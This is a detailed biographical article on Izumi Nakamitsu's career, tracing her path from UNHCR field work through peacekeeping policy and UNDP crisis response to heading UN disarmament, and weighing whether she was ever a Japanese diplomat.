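# Izumi Nakamitsu: Career from the UN Refugee Agency to Head of UN Disarmament

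## Who is Izumi Nakamitsu, and did she come from Japan's foreign ministry?

Izumi Nakamitsu (中満泉), born in Tokyo in 1963, is the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. She took up the post on 1 May 2017 and still holds it in 2026. She heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), whose staff work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on conventional arms, and increasingly on cyberattacks, weapons in space and the military use of AI. Earlier, she worked for the UN on refugees, peacekeeping and development, apart from ten years in Stockholm and Tokyo.

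Izumi Nakamitsu is Japanese and has spent most of her career as an official of international organisations. People often call her a Japanese diplomat, but neither the UN's biography of her nor her own accounts include a post in Japan's foreign ministry.

### The office and its powers

UNODA is part of the UN Secretariat, whose staff answer to the Secretary-General and not to the member states. In a Japanese-language introduction to the UN, Nihon University (2020) stresses that the UN is not a world government and makes no laws. The Secretariat supports the UN's other main organs and administers the programmes and policies they adopt. Governments make decisions about weapons mainly in the General Assembly and its First Committee, the Disarmament Commission, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where they negotiate treaties. GICHD's *United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)*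 (2022), a summary by a demining centre in Geneva, describes the office's job as "substantive and organisational support" to all of these bodies.

The title of High Representative dates from 2007. Ban Ki-moon, then the new Secretary-General, wanted to reorganise the Department for Disarmament Affairs, but developing and European states in particular objected that his plan would lower disarmament's profile. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, he then proposed an office under a High Representative, who would keep the department head's rank and have direct access to the Secretary-General. The General Assembly backed this in resolution 61/257. In the draft of that resolution, the Assembly also welcomed the High Representative's role in the Secretariat's policy decisions. NTI's *UN Office of Disarmament Affairs*, a profile by an American non-proliferation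 organisation, calls the result a compromise that renamed the department and its head but left its staff, structure and mandate unchanged. The office had 108 staff at the beginning of 2009.

The Secretary-General set out the duties in a bulletin the following year (United Nations, 2008). The High Representative is accountable to him and responsible for everything the office does. She advises him on arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation and related security questions, and represents him on them when he asks. The role gives her authority over her own staff, but not over any government's arsenal.

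Nakamitsu has to rely on briefing, convening and persuasion in her work with governments. In December 2023, for example, she briefed the Security Council on the diversion and trafficking of small arms, as recorded in UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2023)* (2023). The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so a single member can hold it up, and she could not impose a work programme on it. It had been deadlocked for years when she arrived. She told UN News in 2017 that many members shared the frustration and had set up a working group on the way ahead. She urged them to be inventive and promised to support their efforts. In a newspaper interview that the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *disarmament affairs* (2017) summarises, she said she meant to support talks between states "quietly".

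Some of the office's work is more hands-on, usually because a treaty has left a gap. Nakamitsu gave examples in *「ドアを開ける」ように軍縮を進展させよう* (2017), an interview with the Japanese foreign-policy magazine *Gaikō* (外交, "Diplomacy"). The convention banning biological weapons has no agency to implement it, so UNODA houses a small support unit that does part of that job. The convention banning chemical weapons is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has no jurisdiction over countries outside the treaty. The General Assembly therefore gave the Secretary-General his own mechanism for investigating such cases, which the Security Council later endorsed. The UN used it in 2013 to investigate chemical weapons in Syria, which had not yet joined the convention. UNODA also keeps regional offices in Peru, Nepal and Togo, which help governments manage and destroy weapons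 and report on their arms.

### Her rank, and who appoints her

The Secretary-General chooses the High Representative. António Guterres announced Nakamitsu's appointment on 29 March 2017, as successor to Kim Won-soo of South Korea, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General.

She had explained the UN's ranks a few months earlier, in an October 2016 interview with The Daily Princetonian, Princeton University's student newspaper. The Secretary-General is at the top, followed by the Deputy Secretary-General, Under-Secretaries-General, Assistant Secretaries-General (her rank at the time) and directors. She said that appointments up to director are career appointments, while those from Assistant Secretary-General upwards are political. "Political" here describes how the Secretary-General fills the job, and it doesn't make the holder a delegate of her government.

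UN and other officials told The Japan Times that Nakamitsu would be the first Japanese woman to become an Under-Secretary-General at the headquarters Secretariat. The qualifier "at the headquarters Secretariat" matters because another Japanese woman, Sadako Ogata, had led the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), which has its own headquarters in Geneva, through most of the 1990s.

### Education and the choice of the UN

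Nakamitsu earned a law degree at Waseda University in Tokyo and then a Master of Science in Foreign Service at Georgetown University in Washington. Georgetown's *Izumi Nakamitsu* places her in the class of 1989. The master's is an academic degree in international affairs and does not admit graduates to a diplomatic corps, though its name may have contributed to the idea that she was a diplomat.

One of her professors there was Madeleine Albright, who was then an academic. In the Princeton interview, Nakamitsu remembered her as a former US ambassador to the UN, but Albright did not take that post until 1993. She became Secretary of State in 1997.

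Explaining why she chose the UN, Nakamitsu said her family had been in public service for generations and she wanted to do the same kind of work, but "not in Japan, but abroad". She told The Daily Princetonian about the frustrations of a huge bureaucracy, but said she was drawn to a place where she could use her head while her motive came from the heart, by which she meant helping the most vulnerable people. She was recalling the decision 27 years later and may have made it sound simpler than it was. With a law degree, a master's in foreign service and a family of public servants, she would have been an obvious candidate for Japan's foreign ministry, but by her own account she wanted to serve elsewhere.

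### The career in dates

The United Nations press release of March 2017, *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*, has the fullest official list of her posts, but it dates only those from 1998 onwards. The starting year of 1989 comes from Nakamitsu herself, The Japan Times, and the timeline accompanying *「世界の平和」と「市民の安全」を守る「軍縮」の最前線で*, a profile in *Elle Japan* by the journalist Mayumi Yawataya.

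| Dates | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Master's degree in foreign service | Georgetown University, Washington |
| From 1989 | Field operations in Turkey, northern Iraq and the former Yugoslavia; work in the office of Assistant High Commissioner Sergio Vieira de Mello | UNHCR |
| Before the move to Stockholm in 1998 | Member of Secretary-General Kofi Annan's UN reform team | UN Secretariat, New York |
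| 1998–2004 | Chef de cabinet (head of the leader's private office) and director of planning and coordination | International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), Stockholm |
| 2005–2008 | Professor of international relations; also visiting senior adviser on peacebuilding at the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the government's aid agency | Hitotsubashi University, Tokyo |
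| 2008–2012 | Director, Division of Policy, Evaluation and Training | UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations |
| 2012–2014 | Director, Asia and the Middle East Division | UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations |
| 2014–2017 | Assistant Administrator heading the Crisis Response Unit, with the rank of Assistant Secretary-General | UN Development Programme (UNDP) |
| 2016–2017 | Special Adviser ad interim on follow-up to the summit on refugees and migrants | United Nations |
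| 1 May 2017 to the present | High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General | UNODA |

The UN says she was at International IDEA until 2004, while Yawataya says she was back in Japan in 2003. She may have kept the post for a time after the move, but neither account explains the overlap.

### Diplomat or international civil servant

A diplomat follows her government's instructions, defends its position in negotiations whatever she privately thinks, and reports back to the ministry. An international civil servant works for the organisation. The difference is partly a legal one, because Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government and obliges governments not to try to influence them. Although Nakamitsu is Japanese, she speaks for the Secretary-General in disarmament meetings, while Japan's ambassador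 speaks for Japan.

Nakamitsu is easily mistaken for a former Japanese foreign ministry official, partly because the UN announces its senior appointments by nationality. It calls her "Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan", just as it called her predecessor "Kim Won-soo of the Republic of Korea". UN Geneva's 2026 page *Nakamitsu Izumi* lists her under Japan in a section on permanent missions, the embassies that countries keep at the UN. Two Japanese who ran UN disarmament before her, Nobuyasu Abe and Nobuaki Tanaka, did come from the foreign ministry. iNFOnews' *Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan appointed new UN disarmament chief* described her more accurately in 2017 as "a veteran U.N. official from Japan".

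The main evidence against a foreign ministry career is the United Nations announcement. Its list of her positions has almost no gaps from 1998 on and includes even a visiting advisership, so it would be strange to leave out time as a diplomat. Before 1998 it lists only UN jobs. Her own career summary for the Princeton newspaper also goes from UNHCR to Annan's reform team, then to Stockholm and back to the UN. The profile published with the 外交 interview, which the foreign ministry hosts on its website, mentions no ministry post either. It is weaker evidence, though, because it is selective and also omits her years in Stockholm and at Hitotsubashi.

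She didn't sound like a ministry insider in that interview either. She said Japan's domestic affairs were what she understood least. She also told the magazine that Japan's decision to withdraw its troops from UN peacekeeping in South Sudan had looked sudden and was hard to understand from abroad, which a serving Japanese diplomat would be very unlikely to say in print.

Her closest link to the ministry was a council seat she held while she was a professor. The UN and Georgetown both list her as a member of the "Foreign Exchange Council to Japan's Foreign Minister". Neither describes the council's work, so it is hard to judge how significant her membership was. Some short biographies online call her "an advisor to the Japanese Foreign Minister", which sounds like a job in the minister's office. Her advisory work at JICA was also for the Japanese government, but JICA is an agency separate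 from the ministry.

The ministry could also have played a part through the Junior Professional Officer scheme, under which Japan pays for young nationals to work in international organisations. Kwansei Gakuin University's *卒業生インタビュー 中井 俊介さん* (2022), an interview with a graduate who got in, describes the scheme as the foreign ministry sending young talent abroad. UNHCR takes such officers, including Haruko Kudo, whom Eminoğlu (2021) interviewed while she was working on refugee protection in the Turkish city of Gaziantep with Japanese funding. Nakamitsu joined UNHCR in her mid-twenties, straight from a master's degree, so it would be reasonable to guess that she came in by this route.

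The record does not show that Nakamitsu was a Junior Professional Officer, so saying she was would only be a guess. The UN announcement, the *Gaikō* profile and the *Elle Japan* timeline all place her at UNHCR but don't say how the agency recruited her. In an earlier set of profiles of Japanese women at the UN, in *Brave New WOMEN*, Yawataya (2015) wrote that another official, Shoko Noda, left a private company to join the UN through the Junior Professional Officer scheme. The same journalist's timeline doesn't mention the scheme for Nakamitsu, which is slight evidence that she didn't use it, though a magazine timeline leaves out a great deal.

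Even if Nakamitsu had been a Junior Professional Officer, that would not make her a former diplomat. In career-seminar slides on a Japanese embassy's website, *国連機関におけるキャリア構築の一例* ("One Example of Building a Career in UN Agencies"), 宇野 treats the Junior Professional Officer post and work at the foreign ministry as separate options. Junior Professional Officers gain the same work experience as regular UN staff, with some support from Japan's missions. 宇野 also recommends a fixed-term job at the foreign ministry to people aiming for the UN, because it teaches them how the Japanese government sees things, but notes that the way of working there is completely different.

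### Other errors in short biographies

Nakamitsu first joined the UN in 1989. She returned in 2008 after a decade away, through open recruitment, according to Yawataya. The most misleading mistake is the claim that her UN career began in 2008, which omits her time at the refugee agency and on the reform team and makes her look like a professor whom the UN hired straight into a director's job.

Some accounts also date the start of her present job to 29 March 2017. Guterres announced the appointment that day, but she was still at UNDP, and *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a biography on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 1 May as the day she took over. The same accounts list her at UNDP from June 2014 until June 2018, which would mean she held two full-time jobs for more than a year. The 2018 date may be when her successor there arrived. The Japan Times gives November 2014 for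 her start at UNDP, while the UN gives only the year.

Nastranis (2017), in *Nakamitsu's Choice As UN Disarmament Chief Is Significant*, counts her as the second woman and third Japanese in the job. She is the second woman, after Angela Kane of Germany, who held the post from 2012 to 2015. The count of Japanese leaves out Yasushi Akashi, who ran the old Department for Disarmament Affairs from 1987 to 1991; including him makes her the fourth. Sant'Egidio's *Nakamitsu Izumi* (2024), a speaker's biography from a Catholic peace organisation, misnames her Stockholm employer as an institute for "Electoral Systems", and the United Nations' own leadership page, *Office for Disarmament Affairs*, misspells her surname as "Nakamitzu".

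## What did she do at the refugee agency, and why did she leave the UN for ten years?

Nakamitsu joined UNHCR in 1989, when the agency was close to breaking down. *As It Happened* (Morris, 2024), a memoir of nearly three decades at UNHCR, describes how two High Commissioners resigned in little over a year while a shortage of money threatened vital aid. UN headquarters in New York effectively ran the agency for more than two months. The next High Commissioner, Sadako Ogata, arrived in February 1991 and stayed for almost ten years. She was a Japanese professor who, unlike Nakamitsu, had also been a diplomat at Japan's mission to the UN. Nakamitsu calls her a mentor.

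Under Ogata, UNHCR responded to one emergency after another, and its budget and staff more than doubled. Nakamitsu worked on several of these emergencies, though the order and length of her postings are partly inferred.

### Turkey and northern Iraq

In international law, a refugee is someone who has left their own country, and UNHCR's main task is to ensure that other countries let refugees in and don't send them back. The Kurdish crisis of 1991 did not fit that model. After the Gulf War, Iraq's army put down a Kurdish uprising, and about 1.7 million Kurds fled. Iran asked for help and admitted those who reached it. Turkey, which was fighting its own Kurdish rebels, would not open its border, and about 400,000 people were stuck in the mountains while UNHCR staff waited for them on the Turkish side.

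The American-led coalition offered to bring them down the Iraqi slope and protect them in a "safe haven". Ogata had to decide whether a refugee agency should help people return to the country that had driven them out, under the protection of foreign soldiers. She agreed to help because, as she explained in *Transcript of Interview of Sadako Ogata* (Weiss, 2002), UNHCR could not hold out for entry to Turkey and disregard the lives of the people on the mountaintop. But her decision let Turkey keep its border shut, and some of her staff doubted that the agency's mandate allowed it to help. In a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Ogata called the crisis "the real turning point" for humanitarian work after the Cold War. Her staff moved into northern Iraq and worked closely with the coalition's troops, as she later wrote for the United Nations (2015).

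Nakamitsu served on both sides of that border. She was in her late twenties and fairly new to the agency, so she would have been carrying out this policy rather than making it. According to Morris, her work in northern Iraq and then in the former Yugoslavia earned her High Commissioner Ogata's confidence.

Nakamitsu told Seikyo Shimbun, a Japanese Buddhist organisation's daily newspaper, what she had learned from Ogata (*Building the Culture of Peace*, 2020). She said that people who want to help must go where the trouble is, act in a way that will stand up to the judgment of history, and never let bureaucracy or precedent stop them from doing what is right. The decision on the Kurds is a good example of the last lesson.

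### The former Yugoslavia

In the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up, UNHCR led the UN's relief effort. Many of the people it fed were still in Bosnia, either under siege in their own towns or displaced to another part of the country. Aid convoys often needed UN peacekeepers to escort them. Evacuating people whose neighbours were threatening to kill them might save their lives, but it also helped whoever wanted to drive them out.

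In the former Yugoslavia, Nakamitsu worked for UNHCR and on secondment to Yasushi Akashi, a former UN disarmament chief who led the whole UN mission, including its troops, as the Secretary-General's special representative. He held that post in 1994 and 1995, so her secondment must fall in those years. It gave her experience inside a peacekeeping mission well before she joined the UN department that ran peacekeeping.

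Nakamitsu often talks about two people she met in Bosnia, and told Yawataya about both. One was a grandmother in the town of Tuzla who had fled her home. Four generations of men in the woman's family had gone to war: her father had fought in the First World War and her husband in the Second, and she had now sent her son and grandson to the Bosnian war. Nakamitsu said she first really understood the UN Charter's opening promise "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war" after this conversation. She came away convinced that the UN's job was to keep war from passing from one generation to the next.

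The other was a Croat whose Muslim friend had died. He hid the friend's wife and daughter at great risk, then brought them to UNHCR's office so they could get out. Nakamitsu compared him to the people who hid Jews during the Second World War, and said there were many like him in the war zones. She says that meeting such people when she was young has kept her motivated in her disarmament work.

She told these stories more than twenty years later to a magazine profiling her as head of disarmament, and she may well have chosen ones that suited the job. They are still the most specific things she has said about her time in the field, for which the official record gives only place names.

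Her book *危機の現場に立つ* ("Standing at the Scene of Crisis"), published in 2017, is the other first-hand source. It is probably the book she described to *Gaikō* that spring, when she said she had just finished one on international society and politics for readers from about ten to the end of high school. She had worked on it for two and a half years and included the pronunciation beside the Chinese characters so that her daughters, whose Japanese was not strong after years abroad, could read it. A children's book about the UN's work by a senior UN official is good evidence of what she thinks matters, but it is unlikely to be frank about colleagues or failures.

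### Rwanda, and Sergio Vieira de Mello's office

Nakamitsu told The Daily Princetonian that she was also on a task force for the Great Lakes region of Africa and the Rwandan refugee crisis, but did not describe her work on it. After the genocide of 1994, about a quarter of Rwanda's population was outside the country, much of it in camps in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The men who had carried out the killings were also in the camps, where they controlled and intimidated the other refugees, so UNHCR was feeding the killers as well as the people they intimidated.

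Ogata looked for someone to separate the fighters from the refugees but, as she told Weiss, got very little support. In 1996 the Security Council authorised a multinational force, which left before it had done anything. By then the camps had come under attack and war was spreading into Zaire. Soldiers had made UNHCR's work possible in northern Iraq, but governments would not send any to do the dangerous work in Zaire, and the agency had no good solution. When the refugees went home, UNHCR stayed on in Rwanda and built houses because the development agencies were too slow to start. Donors then complained that it was overstepping its role.

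At headquarters in Geneva, Nakamitsu became special assistant to Sergio Vieira de Mello, the Assistant High Commissioner. He was a Brazilian who became one of the UN's best-known troubleshooters before a bomb killed him in Baghdad in 2003. He took that post in 1996 and Nakamitsu was in New York by early 1997, so she probably spent about a year in his office while he held it.

### Kofi Annan's reform team

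Kofi Annan became Secretary-General on 1 January 1997, having promised reform, while the United States was withholding part of its dues. He chose Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman who had run the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, to lead the effort. Nakamitsu covered humanitarian work on Strong's small team while still on UNHCR's staff. Short biographies mention her role in one line, but the faxes and memos that Morris quotes from UNHCR's archives make this the best-documented episode of her early career.

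The argument was about who should coordinate relief in a war. After the Kurdish crisis, the General Assembly had created the post of Emergency Relief Coordinator, and the then Secretary-General had built a Department of Humanitarian Affairs around it. The department was supposed to coordinate UNHCR, the children's agency UNICEF and the World Food Programme, but it had no authority over them and little money or field experience. The agencies complained that it mostly produced meetings and paperwork.

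On 14 April 1997 Nakamitsu sent Ogata a strictly confidential fax. Strong had told her to work out how to abolish the department and to consult nobody at UNHCR except Ogata. She set out two options:

- UNHCR would become a single UN agency for all humanitarian affairs. Strong leaned towards this and talked of dissolving the World Food Programme as well. The General Assembly would have had to revise the agencies' mandates.
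- UNHCR would stay as it was, but the High Commissioner would also become Emergency Relief Coordinator and take over some of the department's work. Strong's deputy, Miles Stoby, preferred this. It needed no new mandate and was less of a threat to UNHCR's legal work for refugees.

Within two weeks she had a twelve-page draft chapter in which she argued for moving the coordinator's functions to UNHCR. By then the department that would lose those functions had heard about the proposal. Its head was Akashi, her former chief in Yugoslavia, and she joked in her covering note to Ogata, "I now fear for my life."

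She wrote up Strong's ideas and also helped change them. At a staff meeting on 7 May he was still pressing for a single agency, and she, Stoby and others persuaded him to begin with only UNHCR and the department. She also suggested keeping the World Food Programme independent, as a logistics service for both relief and development. Strong liked this, and she thought it might be the only way he would let the programme survive.

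The plan failed in June. The department fought it, the World Food Programme saw it as a threat to its standing, and UNICEF wanted to protect its role with children in emergencies. Ogata had asked for and received an assurance that Annan was committed to giving her the coordinator's job, but on 24 June it turned out to mean nothing. "There will not be much to implement," Nakamitsu wrote a week before Annan's report came out on 16 July. The report abolished the department only "in its present form" and replaced it with a smaller coordination office, which Vieira de Mello took over in January 1998.

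Ogata told Weiss that the affair was one of her most painful experiences, and that she had never asked for the extra role. Weiss (1998), in *Humanitarian Shell Games*, ranked the department's fate first among the reform package's disappointments. Morris also thinks the plan had a good chance of improving the UN's response to wars. But Ogata and Morris were both at UNHCR, and Weiss favoured consolidation.

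There were reasonable objections to giving UNHCR a general coordinating role. UNHCR often has to confront governments over how they treat refugees, and some of its own managers feared that the new role would weaken that work. The other agencies could also ask whether UNHCR would be neutral when it assigned tasks and raised money. The way Nakamitsu's chapter came about would not have reassured them. She was a UNHCR employee drafting a plan that enlarged UNHCR, and the head of its New York office wrote to Ogata that the two of them had "contributed extensively" to her paper. But Strong wanted UNHCR at the centre before she started writing, and she was following his instructions.

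### Stockholm and International IDEA

Nakamitsu left for a personal reason. She told The Daily Princetonian that after her time on the reform team, she met her future husband, a Swedish diplomat, and "took some time off" to work on democracy support in Stockholm. They moved there in 1998. In explaining her departure, she did not mention that the reform had failed a few months earlier.

During her "time off" from the UN, she held a senior job at International IDEA, which helps countries run elections, write constitutions and build up their parliaments and parties. It does research, publishes guidelines and advises governments and election officials. Its first publications included handbooks on designing an electoral system, on democracy in countries with deep-rooted conflicts, and on women in parliament.

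The institute belongs to its member states, whose council approves its programme and budget, and it is not part of the UN. Sweden took the initiative in founding it in 1995, and thirteen other countries were also founders, including India, South Africa, Chile, Costa Rica and Australia. People can mistake it for a Swedish aid agency because of its address and origins. Japan is only an observer, so Nakamitsu was not filling a Japanese seat.

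She arrived three years after the institute was founded and became chef de cabinet and director of planning and coordination. As chef de cabinet she worked closely with the secretary-general, and her planning role presumably involved her in the work programme. That may have been awkward, because a board of individuals originally drew up the programme without consulting the council of states, which then had to approve and pay for it. The institute later changed this arrangement. The biographies give her titles but no particular projects, so her own contribution is hard to judge.

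Family leave might explain why the sources disagree on whether she left the institute in 2003 or 2004. In Yawataya's timeline, Nakamitsu's second daughter was born the year after the move to Japan, so Nakamitsu could have remained formally employed by the institute for a while.

### Tokyo: Hitotsubashi University and JICA

In 2005 Nakamitsu became a professor of international relations at Hitotsubashi University's School of International and Public Policy, a graduate school in Tokyo that opened that year. The school prepares people for careers in government and international organisations as well as in research, so her experience was clearly useful there even though her official résumé lists no doctorate. Her biographies name no courses or academic publications from these three years, and calling her a scholar who later joined the UN would be a stretch.

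She was also a visiting senior adviser on peacebuilding at JICA while she held the professorship and a seat on the foreign minister's advisory council. Peacebuilding is work to keep a country from returning to war, for example by restoring public services and finding jobs for former fighters. JICA approached it through development, whereas at UNHCR she had approached it through emergency relief.

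She was also back in an organisation led by Ogata, who was president of JICA from October 2003 to March 2012. Ogata continued to insist on fieldwork at JICA, and argued that aid had to help communities run their own affairs as well as strengthen governments. She already knew and trusted Nakamitsu, so she may have influenced the appointment, though the biographies do not say who chose Nakamitsu. Nakamitsu held the advisory post until 2008, when she went back to the UN to work on peacekeeping.

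## What did she do in peacekeeping, crisis response and the refugee summit follow-up?

In 2008 Nakamitsu became director of policy, evaluation and training, through open recruitment, in the Department of Peacekeeping Operations, which ran the UN's missions from New York. According to *Policy, Evaluation and Training Division (DPET)*, a page on the UN's Peacekeeping Resource Hub training website, the division writes the doctrine for missions, evaluates how they apply it, collects lessons from the field and turns them into standard training. The job also involved travel, and Yawataya lists Congo, Sudan, South Sudan, Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire, Syria and Lebanon among the places she visited from 2008 onwards.

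The department was rethinking its work at the time, and in July 2009 it issued a reform paper, New Horizon, with the department that supplied the missions. UN News' *Efforts ongoing to achieve robust peacekeeping, say top UN officials* (2009) lists the paper's three main problems: how forcefully peacekeepers should act, how they should protect civilians, and which peacebuilding tasks they should take on. Nakamitsu's work on protecting civilians is better documented than her work on the other two.

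### Guidance on protecting civilians

The Security Council first ordered peacekeepers to protect civilians in 1999, in Sierra Leone. Such orders require a mission to protect people under imminent threat of physical violence, but only within its capabilities and in the areas where it has deployed. In 2009, commanders still had no dedicated guidance on what this meant. That year, an independent study that the UN's peacekeeping department and humanitarian office had commissioned found weaknesses at every level, from the Security Council down to the units on the ground.

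Nakamitsu defended the department's answer in a conference speech in Australia, published by the Challenges Forum (2010), a network of peacekeeping organisations. The department's "operational concept" sorted protection work into three tiers. The first is political and includes pressing the parties towards a settlement. The second is physical protection, from patrols up to the use of force. The third is making the surroundings safer in the long run, for example by establishing the rule of law.

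She acknowledged that the concept left some dilemmas unresolved. The host government has the main duty to protect its people, but sometimes its own forces or allies are the attackers. A mission can lose its impartiality if it uses force, but people can die if it holds back. She said mission leaders had been left to handle these dilemmas as they arose.

Governments also had to approve the work, and Nakamitsu admitted that discussions in the General Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping were "at times difficult". The committee let the department go ahead and asked for a framework to help missions write protection strategies, training modules, and an outline of the resources required. The missions in Congo, Sudan and Darfur already had strategies, but these differed widely. Nakamitsu suggested that every strategy should at least state its purpose, assess threats and provide early warning,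 divide responsibilities with the government, set up coordination with other agencies, and report limitations to the Security Council. Her staff were also designing exercises in which trainees had to respond to a sudden influx of refugees or a breakdown of law and order.

Another speaker on her panel, the Brazilian general Carlos dos Santos Cruz, doubted that the missions' problem was a lack of documents. He had fought the gangs of Port-au-Prince as the UN's commander in Haiti. He said the concept relied on host governments to protect civilians, but "while we may follow the book, they do not." He also said his mission had protected civilians without a mandate to do so, although the UN lists it among the missions that had one. He attributed its success to good troops, good intelligence and leaders who interpreted their orders broadly.

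Four years later, the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services confirmed in *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) that the department had produced most of what Nakamitsu described. The department had issued the concept and a set of lessons in 2010, the strategy framework in 2011 and a guide to resources in 2012. Almost every mission with a protection mandate had a strategy or was writing one.

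Peacekeepers' behaviour during attacks had changed much less. The inspectors counted 507 incidents involving civilians in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013, and missions reported an immediate response to only 101 (20 per cent). The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, which Sudan and South Sudan both claim, and below 10 per cent in South Sudan. In August 2011, fighters in South Sudan killed about 600 people in a rival community's towns, and the mission reported responding only afterwards. Even when peacekeepers were present, they almost never used force.

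The count leaves out attacks that a patrol deterred, and in most cases nobody from the mission was close enough to intervene. But the inspectors also found deeper causes. National contingents answered to their own capitals as well as to the UN commander, soldiers feared punishment if they used force wrongly, and governments disagreed about when to use it at all. A training division could not fix this, and Nakamitsu had warned in 2010 that the department's efforts would not be enough unless the Security Council and governments dealt with the dilemmas themselves. The three tiers remain in the UN's 2023 policy, which the Stimson Center's *Protection of Civilians in the Context of Peace Operations* quotes, with the first now called "protection through dialogue and engagement".

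### Syria, Lebanon and Afghanistan

In 2012 Nakamitsu became director of the peacekeeping department's Asia and Middle East division, which linked headquarters with the missions in those regions. She later told The Daily Princetonian that she ran operations in Syria and Lebanon and dealt with Afghanistan. "Ran" is slightly imprecise, since each mission had its own head on the ground. Lebanon had a large peacekeeping force in the south, near the line with Israel. The department also managed the UN's civilian mission in Afghanistan while NATO-led troops prepared to hand over security to the Afghan government.

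Her role in Syria is easy to overstate. In April 2012 the Security Council authorised up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire that Kofi Annan, by then a UN and Arab League envoy, had negotiated with President Bashar al-Assad. In *Opening Statement to Press in Damascus*, General Robert Mood stressed that his observers were there to monitor an end to the violence and could not stop it themselves. The fighting soon got worse, and the observers suspended their work on 15 June. According to UN Peacekeeping's *Monitoring a cessation of armed violence in all its forms*, the Council extended the mission by 30 days in July and set conditions for any further extension. The parties did not meet those conditions. In August Edmond Mulet of the peacekeeping department announced the end of the mission, according to IPS's *U.N. to Close Syria Observer Mission* (2012).

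Nakamitsu's division covered Syria, so she would have handled the observer mission from New York if she had started by then. But the UN gives only the year of her move, and its biographies of her do not mention the mission. That is too little evidence to credit her with setting it up or blame her for its failure.

Her work with an older mission, the UN Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF), is clearer. UNDOF has monitored a buffer zone between Israeli and Syrian troops on the Golan Heights since 1974. Its job was to keep the two armies apart, and it was poorly equipped for Syria's civil war, which had reached the zone by early 2013. UNDOF (2013) reported that Nakamitsu visited on 15 February, met the force commander, heard a detailed briefing from one of his officers and toured positions in the Austrian and Filipino sectors. She also met Syria's defence minister and deputy foreign minister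 in Damascus, and left for the Lebanese border the next day. Less than three weeks later, Syrian rebels seized 21 Filipino peacekeepers, and in June Austria decided to withdraw its soldiers.

### Starting development work during a war

In September 2014, Ban Ki-moon chose Nakamitsu to head UNDP's new Crisis Response Unit (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan as Assistant Administrator*, 2014). The unit was part of a reorganisation. Santamaria's *UNDP to establish crisis response unit* (2014) reported that UNDP planned to cut senior posts, move staff from New York to regional and country offices, and save up to 10 per cent of its staffing costs. The president of the UN Staff Union said many employees were worried about how management was making these decisions.

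UNDP wanted the unit to get experts into a crisis faster and to ease the transition from relief to development. Nakamitsu called it "my little unit" in IPS's *UNDP Unveils Blueprint for Swift, Unified Crisis Response* (2015). The unit's main job was to get the different parts of UNDP to act together.

Nakamitsu told the Princeton newspaper in October 2016 that development agencies had to start work while fighting was still going on. Traditionally, relief workers and mediators go in during a war, peacekeepers follow once there is an agreement, and development agencies wait until the country is fairly stable. If the war doesn't end, the development agencies never arrive, and Syria's war was already in its sixth year.

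In an interview with Igoe (2016), in *The UNDP's take on the humanitarian-development nexus and #WHS16*, Nakamitsu credited Ogata with raising the gap between relief and development in the mid-1990s, when both women were at UNHCR. She joked that coming back to it twenty years later meant that "you guys still have not solved it".

The unit had two main tools. One was emergency employment, which paid people in a stricken area to do useful work such as clearing rubble. Nakamitsu thought earning a living gave people more dignity than depending on food aid. The other was helping local governments restore basic services such as water, sanitation and health clinics.

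The second tool is awkward in a civil war, because the local government often belongs to one side. Repairing a town's water supply helps the residents, but it can also strengthen the side in control. Relief agencies that depend on being seen as neutral have reason to be wary of this work, and Nakamitsu did not address this in the interview. Coordination is also difficult in practice. According to an essay from Columbia University's school of international affairs, most people in the field accept that relief, development and peace work should happen together, but in Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan the effort lacked coherence, and UN bodies with the same aims risked duplicating each other's work.

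UNDP's Independent Evaluation Office was more positive in its study of the agency's work in conflict-affected countries between 2014 and 2020. UNDP reported the office's finding that this support had shown its value in "enabling peace and accelerating development". The finding is broad and comes from an office inside the organisation. It also covers several years after Nakamitsu left, including the period after UNDP created a larger Crisis Bureau in late 2018, so it is limited evidence about her unit in particular. UNDP continued to use the approach after she left, and UNDP (2026) gives examples from 18 countries, including Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen.

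### Emergency jobs in Nepal

The unit also responded to natural disasters, including the two large earthquakes that killed 8,790 people and destroyed nearly 500,000 houses in Nepal in April and May 2015. Nepal was at peace, which made the work easier than in Syria. In the hill district of Sindhupalchowk, where more than 90 per cent of homes were damaged, families had little spare land, so they could not rebuild until someone cleared the ruins.

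UNDP's *Rapid Earthquake Recovery in Nepal* (2016) describes the agency's work there. Five foreign demolition experts helped train 105 Nepali engineers, and UNDP sent 82 of them to three village areas to inspect damaged buildings. Local forums and authorities chose the residents who most needed money. These residents worked by hand in teams of 17, taking down the buildings and sorting the stone, wood and steel for reuse. A district committee set their daily wage.

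| Result by the end of 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| People who did paid work | 4,293, of whom 42 per cent were women |
| Buildings demolished | 3,625, including 163 public buildings |
| Debris cleared or reused | About 294,000 cubic metres |
| Value of recovered materials | Nearly $3 million |

The programme had a budget of about $1.9 million. According to a UNDP official quoted by Microsoft, the money came partly from the Crisis Response Unit and partly from Japan. Microsoft's innovation centre in Nepal helped build an app for registering and paying the workers. Of Japan's $1 million, $347,415 went on the cash-for-work scheme. If that covered all the wages, workers received an average of about $81 each, or roughly six weeks of Nepal's average income at the time. UNDP's own share may have paid for further wages.

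That would have helped a family through a bad month or two, but it was not a lasting livelihood. The final report has no figures on what the workers earned afterwards. UNDP wrote the report for a project that Japan had funded, so UNDP had good reason to stress the successes.

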